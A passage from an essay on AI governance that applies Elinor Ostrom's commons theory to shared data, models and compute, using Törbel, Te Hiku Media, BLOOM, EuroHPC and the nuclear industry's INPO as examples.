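All these arrangements leave the model with its owner. Elinor Ostrom's work raises the possibility that the people who depend on a resource could own and govern it together. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Ostrom argued that Garrett Hardin had described open access, in which anyone may use a pasture and no one has made rules. A real commons usually belongs to a limited group that makes rules for its use.

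The Swiss village of Törbel preserved its shared summer pasture for centuries without dividing it or handing it to a distant government. A rule from 1517 forbade villagers to graze more cows there than they could feed through the winter. A local official could fine anyone who sent too many and keep half the money, which gave him a good reason to count carefully.

Ostrom found eight features that long-lived commons tended to share. Törbel had clear boundaries, rules that suited local conditions, and someone to watch for cheating. People affected by the rules could help change them, penalties started small, and members had a cheap way to settle disputes. Governments respected the group's right to organize. Larger systems worked in layers, with small groups inside bigger ones. The failed commons Ostrom studied usually lacked several of these features.

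Garrido-Merchán extends this to AI, arguing that a community can pool data, models or compute and set the terms for using them. His test is whether the people involved make the decisions collectively, so publishing a model's weights is not enough. His taxonomy also includes energy and the benchmarks that measure AI progress as resources a community can govern.

### Data, models and compute in common

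Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, runs a data commons of this kind. In 2018 about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech in Māori in ten days, which Te Hiku used to build speech recognition software. It holds the recordings as a guardian for the community, licenses them only for uses that benefit Māori people, and has refused to sell them to outside companies. This works because Te Hiku can keep the recordings on its own machines, which lets the community exclude people much as a company can.

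The best-known example among models is BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteer researchers built through the BigScience project and released in 2022. It handles 46 human languages, including several that companies had neglected. The volunteers formed working groups to choose the data, design the model and write a license that forbids harmful uses. But anyone can download BLOOM, so its license is as hard to enforce as Meta's.

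Europe's EuroHPC program pools money from the EU and more than 30 countries to buy supercomputers. Researchers apply for time on them, and expert reviewers help decide who gets it. This arrangement works, but taxpayers fund it and governments control it. Garrido-Merchán describes public compute programs as strong on monitoring but weak on collective choice, which makes them more like a state service than like Törbel's pasture.

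BLOOM also depended on public compute, since it was trained on a French government supercomputer. Garrido-Merchán warns that a commons covering only one layer is fragile. A community that controls a model's weights may still need somebody else's chips to train the next model.

### Frontier models and outsiders

Compute is the most obvious obstacle to a frontier model held in common. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and was trained on about 366 billion tokens, which took roughly 6 × (1.76 × 10¹¹) × (3.66 × 10¹¹), or 3.9 × 10²³ operations. A run of 10²⁶ operations is about 260 times larger. Europe's largest supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 advanced Nvidia chips. It could finish such a run in about four months, but the climate scientists and physicists who use it would have no access during that time.

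Better training methods will lower costs enough for a community to train a model as capable as today's best. Companies will also save money, which they can spend on training a larger model.

Governments could buy more chips, so cost isn't a decisive objection. Deciding who should belong to the community is harder. Törbel's villagers knew who belonged, and all of them suffered if the grass ran out. A model that can break into computers affects anyone who relies on a computer. If everyone affected gets a say, the community is most of humanity, which is too large to meet in one place. Ostrom's layers could help, with local groups sending representatives to larger ones. But the top layers would look much like national governments and the agreements between them, which so far bind almost nobody.

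A smaller community can harm outsiders just as a company can. The villagers of Törbel had reason to stop overgrazing because it damaged their own pasture. But if a cooperative of researchers trained a model like Mythos Preview and voted to publish its weights, its members would get a free tool while hospitals elsewhere would face new attacks. The researchers' vote would protect those hospitals no more than a vote of Anthropic's board would. The cooperative would also need property rights and courts to keep control of the model, as a company does.

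Ostrom's ideas may apply better to the developers. There are few of them, they understand each other's work, and a disaster at one would probably lead to strict rules for all. American nuclear operators were in this position after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. Within months they created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), whose inspectors visit every plant and grade it. The grades are confidential, but INPO shares them with the heads of the other companies, and they affect each plant's insurance premiums. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) credits this peer pressure with real improvements in safety.

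It also describes a case in which peer pressure failed. INPO criticized the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety agency, learned that operators had been sleeping in the control room and ordered the plant to shut down. The company's two top executives left the following year.
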